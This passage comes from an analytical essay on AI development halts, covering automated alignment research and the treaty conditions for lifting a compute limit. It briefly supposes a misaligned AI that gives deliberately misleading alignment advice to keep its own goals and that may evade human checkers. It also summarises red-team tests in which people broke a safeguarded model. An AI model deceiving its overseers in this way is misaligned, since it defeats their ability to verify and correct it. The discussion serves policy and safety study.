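Second, MIRI expects that the officials running such an institute would see approving research as part of their job and would keep letting researchers build more capable systems. Officials who reviewed individual safety projects might well be too strict, as the virus rules suggest, but the managers of an institute whose whole purpose was to build advanced AI would have an incentive to be too lenient.

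A more technical objection is that models may become very good at capability research well before they are good at the conceptual part of alignment. Developers can train models to write better programs and proofs because computers can check the results. Nobody has a similar check for whether a new idea about alignment is right, particularly if it concerns systems that don't exist yet. The summary of the roadmap acknowledges that if AI systems are comparatively bad at conceptual work that is hard to verify, then by the time they are good enough at it, they may be able to speed up AI development enormously.

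Current models already show some signs of this gap. Opus 5.5 beats human experts at choosing experiments with a clear score, but the best model in Baig, Joren and Benton's test was only slightly better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers had preferred. The comparison is rough because the researchers often disagreed, but it suggests that AI assistants will be more useful for running alignment experiments than for deciding which ones matter.

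An AI system might also give bad advice on purpose. If people ask a misaligned system how to align its successor, it could propose a method that preserves its own goals, and the people asking may be unable to tell. Plan A's supporters would respond with safeguards, comparisons between different systems and extensive human checking. These would probably catch careless mistakes, but it's much less clear that they would catch a subtle deception in research that the checkers don't fully understand.

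The people who wrote Plan A don't consider the problem solved. When a reader asked how the plan's AI systems would become good enough at philosophy to be trusted with questions about values, one of them agreed that this might be very difficult and wished they had thought about it more carefully. Their alignment roadmap also assumes far less time than Plan A would provide, so the scenario has no equally detailed plan for using the extra years.

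Some supporters of a long halt hope to raise human intelligence through genetic or other technologies, so that smarter researchers could solve alignment without help from dangerous AI. One Plan A author thought that raising most people's intelligence by a large amount would take at least 40 years even if everything went quickly, and noted that many very intelligent people already work at the companies racing to build superintelligence. A small group of exceptional researchers might be available sooner, but the halt would still have to last until they grew up.

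Automated alignment research could still succeed, but these objections suggest treating its parts differently. Existing models can write code, run experiments and search for faults in other models, so this work doesn't require stronger ones, and people can check most of the results. The case for training stronger models rests mainly on conceptual work, where people are least able to check the results.

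### Conditions for lifting a halt

During a halt, researchers have to produce something that would justify ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Lennart Finke, 2026) examines what that could be. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a limit on training computation like MIRI's. When the countries meet a "relaxation condition", they raise the limit by one step, and a high enough limit would amount to ending the agreement.

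Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for deciding when its goal has been met. They mostly set out how a country can leave before then.

Finke quotes three conditions from Scher and colleagues: a consensus that alignment methods for superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. Finke then grades several types of condition by how accurately they track the real risk, how easily countries could verify them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. The table gives the first two grades for four of these types, and the last column adds the research each would require.

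| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Research that has to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Evaluations, so that countries can decide whether to renew |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Monitoring models in use and finding the causes of failures |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Ways to monitor the project, and later the project's own training runs |
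| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Alignment, interpretability, resistance to misuse, and planning for social effects |

The condition that Finke considers most accurate also requires the most research. A fixed date requires the least, but it could pass without anyone having made AI safer. The absence of incidents is only weak evidence of safety, because a system that behaves well under a strict limit could have a much more dangerous successor. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause incidents deliberately.

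"Preparedness" is too vague to put in a treaty, so Finke gives examples of what it could mean. Countries might ask for an AI system with a mathematical proof that it meets certain safety requirements. To get one, researchers would have to extract the algorithms a network has learned, write them out explicitly and prove things about them. This would be extremely valuable for safety, but the same understanding could lead to much more efficient designs. A treaty with this condition would therefore have to permit some of the most sensitive research in the field, presumably in closed facilities.

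Another possible condition is that a system produces no harmful output while skilled people try to elicit it. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours in total attacking a model with improved safeguards. They got harmful output in many cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten test tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty would therefore have to specify who attacks the system and for how long. It would also have to permit research on attacks, as well as new post-training methods for resisting them, which the approved-technique list could block.

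Countries could instead ask for a model whose output researchers can fully explain in terms of features they understand. Article VIII would leave most of this interpretability work unrestricted, and researchers could do much of it on existing models. But a full explanation may also be out of reach, since both of the best-known industry teams have shifted from complete explanations to more practical tools.

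Finke suggests requiring a model above some level of capability for both the resistance test and the full explanation. If countries set that level no higher than today's best models, researchers could try to meet the condition without training anything stronger, and Belrose's objection would be much weaker. But meeting the condition would then show only that people can make today's models safe. If countries set the level higher, somebody would have to train such a model before the treaty's limit could rise, so the treaty would need an exemption for supervised runs above the limit.

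The same difficulty affects MIRI's first condition. Experts could agree that a method works on existing models and still disagree about whether it would work on superintelligence. They might settle this with a theory that predicts how the method behaves in stronger systems, or by training a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, and testing the method on each. MIRI is more hopeful about the first route, and Plan A is more hopeful about the second. A treaty that kept both routes open would have to protect theoretical work now and provide a way to approve larger training runs later.

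A panel of experts could decide when a condition for ending the halt has been met, but Finke expects countries to resist giving it that power. The panel and governments might weigh unemployment and extinction differently, or tolerate different levels of risk. Companies that would profit from ending the halt would also try to meet the wording of any condition without fulfilling its purpose, much as they do with safety benchmarks.

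Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, compared with twelve months in the MIRI draft. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long.

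Five years is short compared with the decades MIRI wants to prepare for, and the agreement could end with alignment unsolved. But the term fits some estimates of algorithmic progress. If progress is 3× a year, a training run at MIRI's ceiling would still fall short of Grok 4 after five years. At 9× a year, it would pass Grok 4 well before then, and the countries would need restrictions on research or a lower ceiling long before the organisation had finished its work.

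Because the conditions would come later, the rules on research would have to allow work that the treaty might turn out to need. Finke points out that the first period would also provide evidence of how the restrictions affect safety research, which the dispute between Belrose and supporters of a halt has lacked. The organisation could record how long safety projects wait for approval, how many it refuses, and which questions teams can't answer with existing models. If good teams repeatedly failed to answer the same question, the countries would have a specific reason to train one stronger model under supervision while the limit stayed in place for everyone else.
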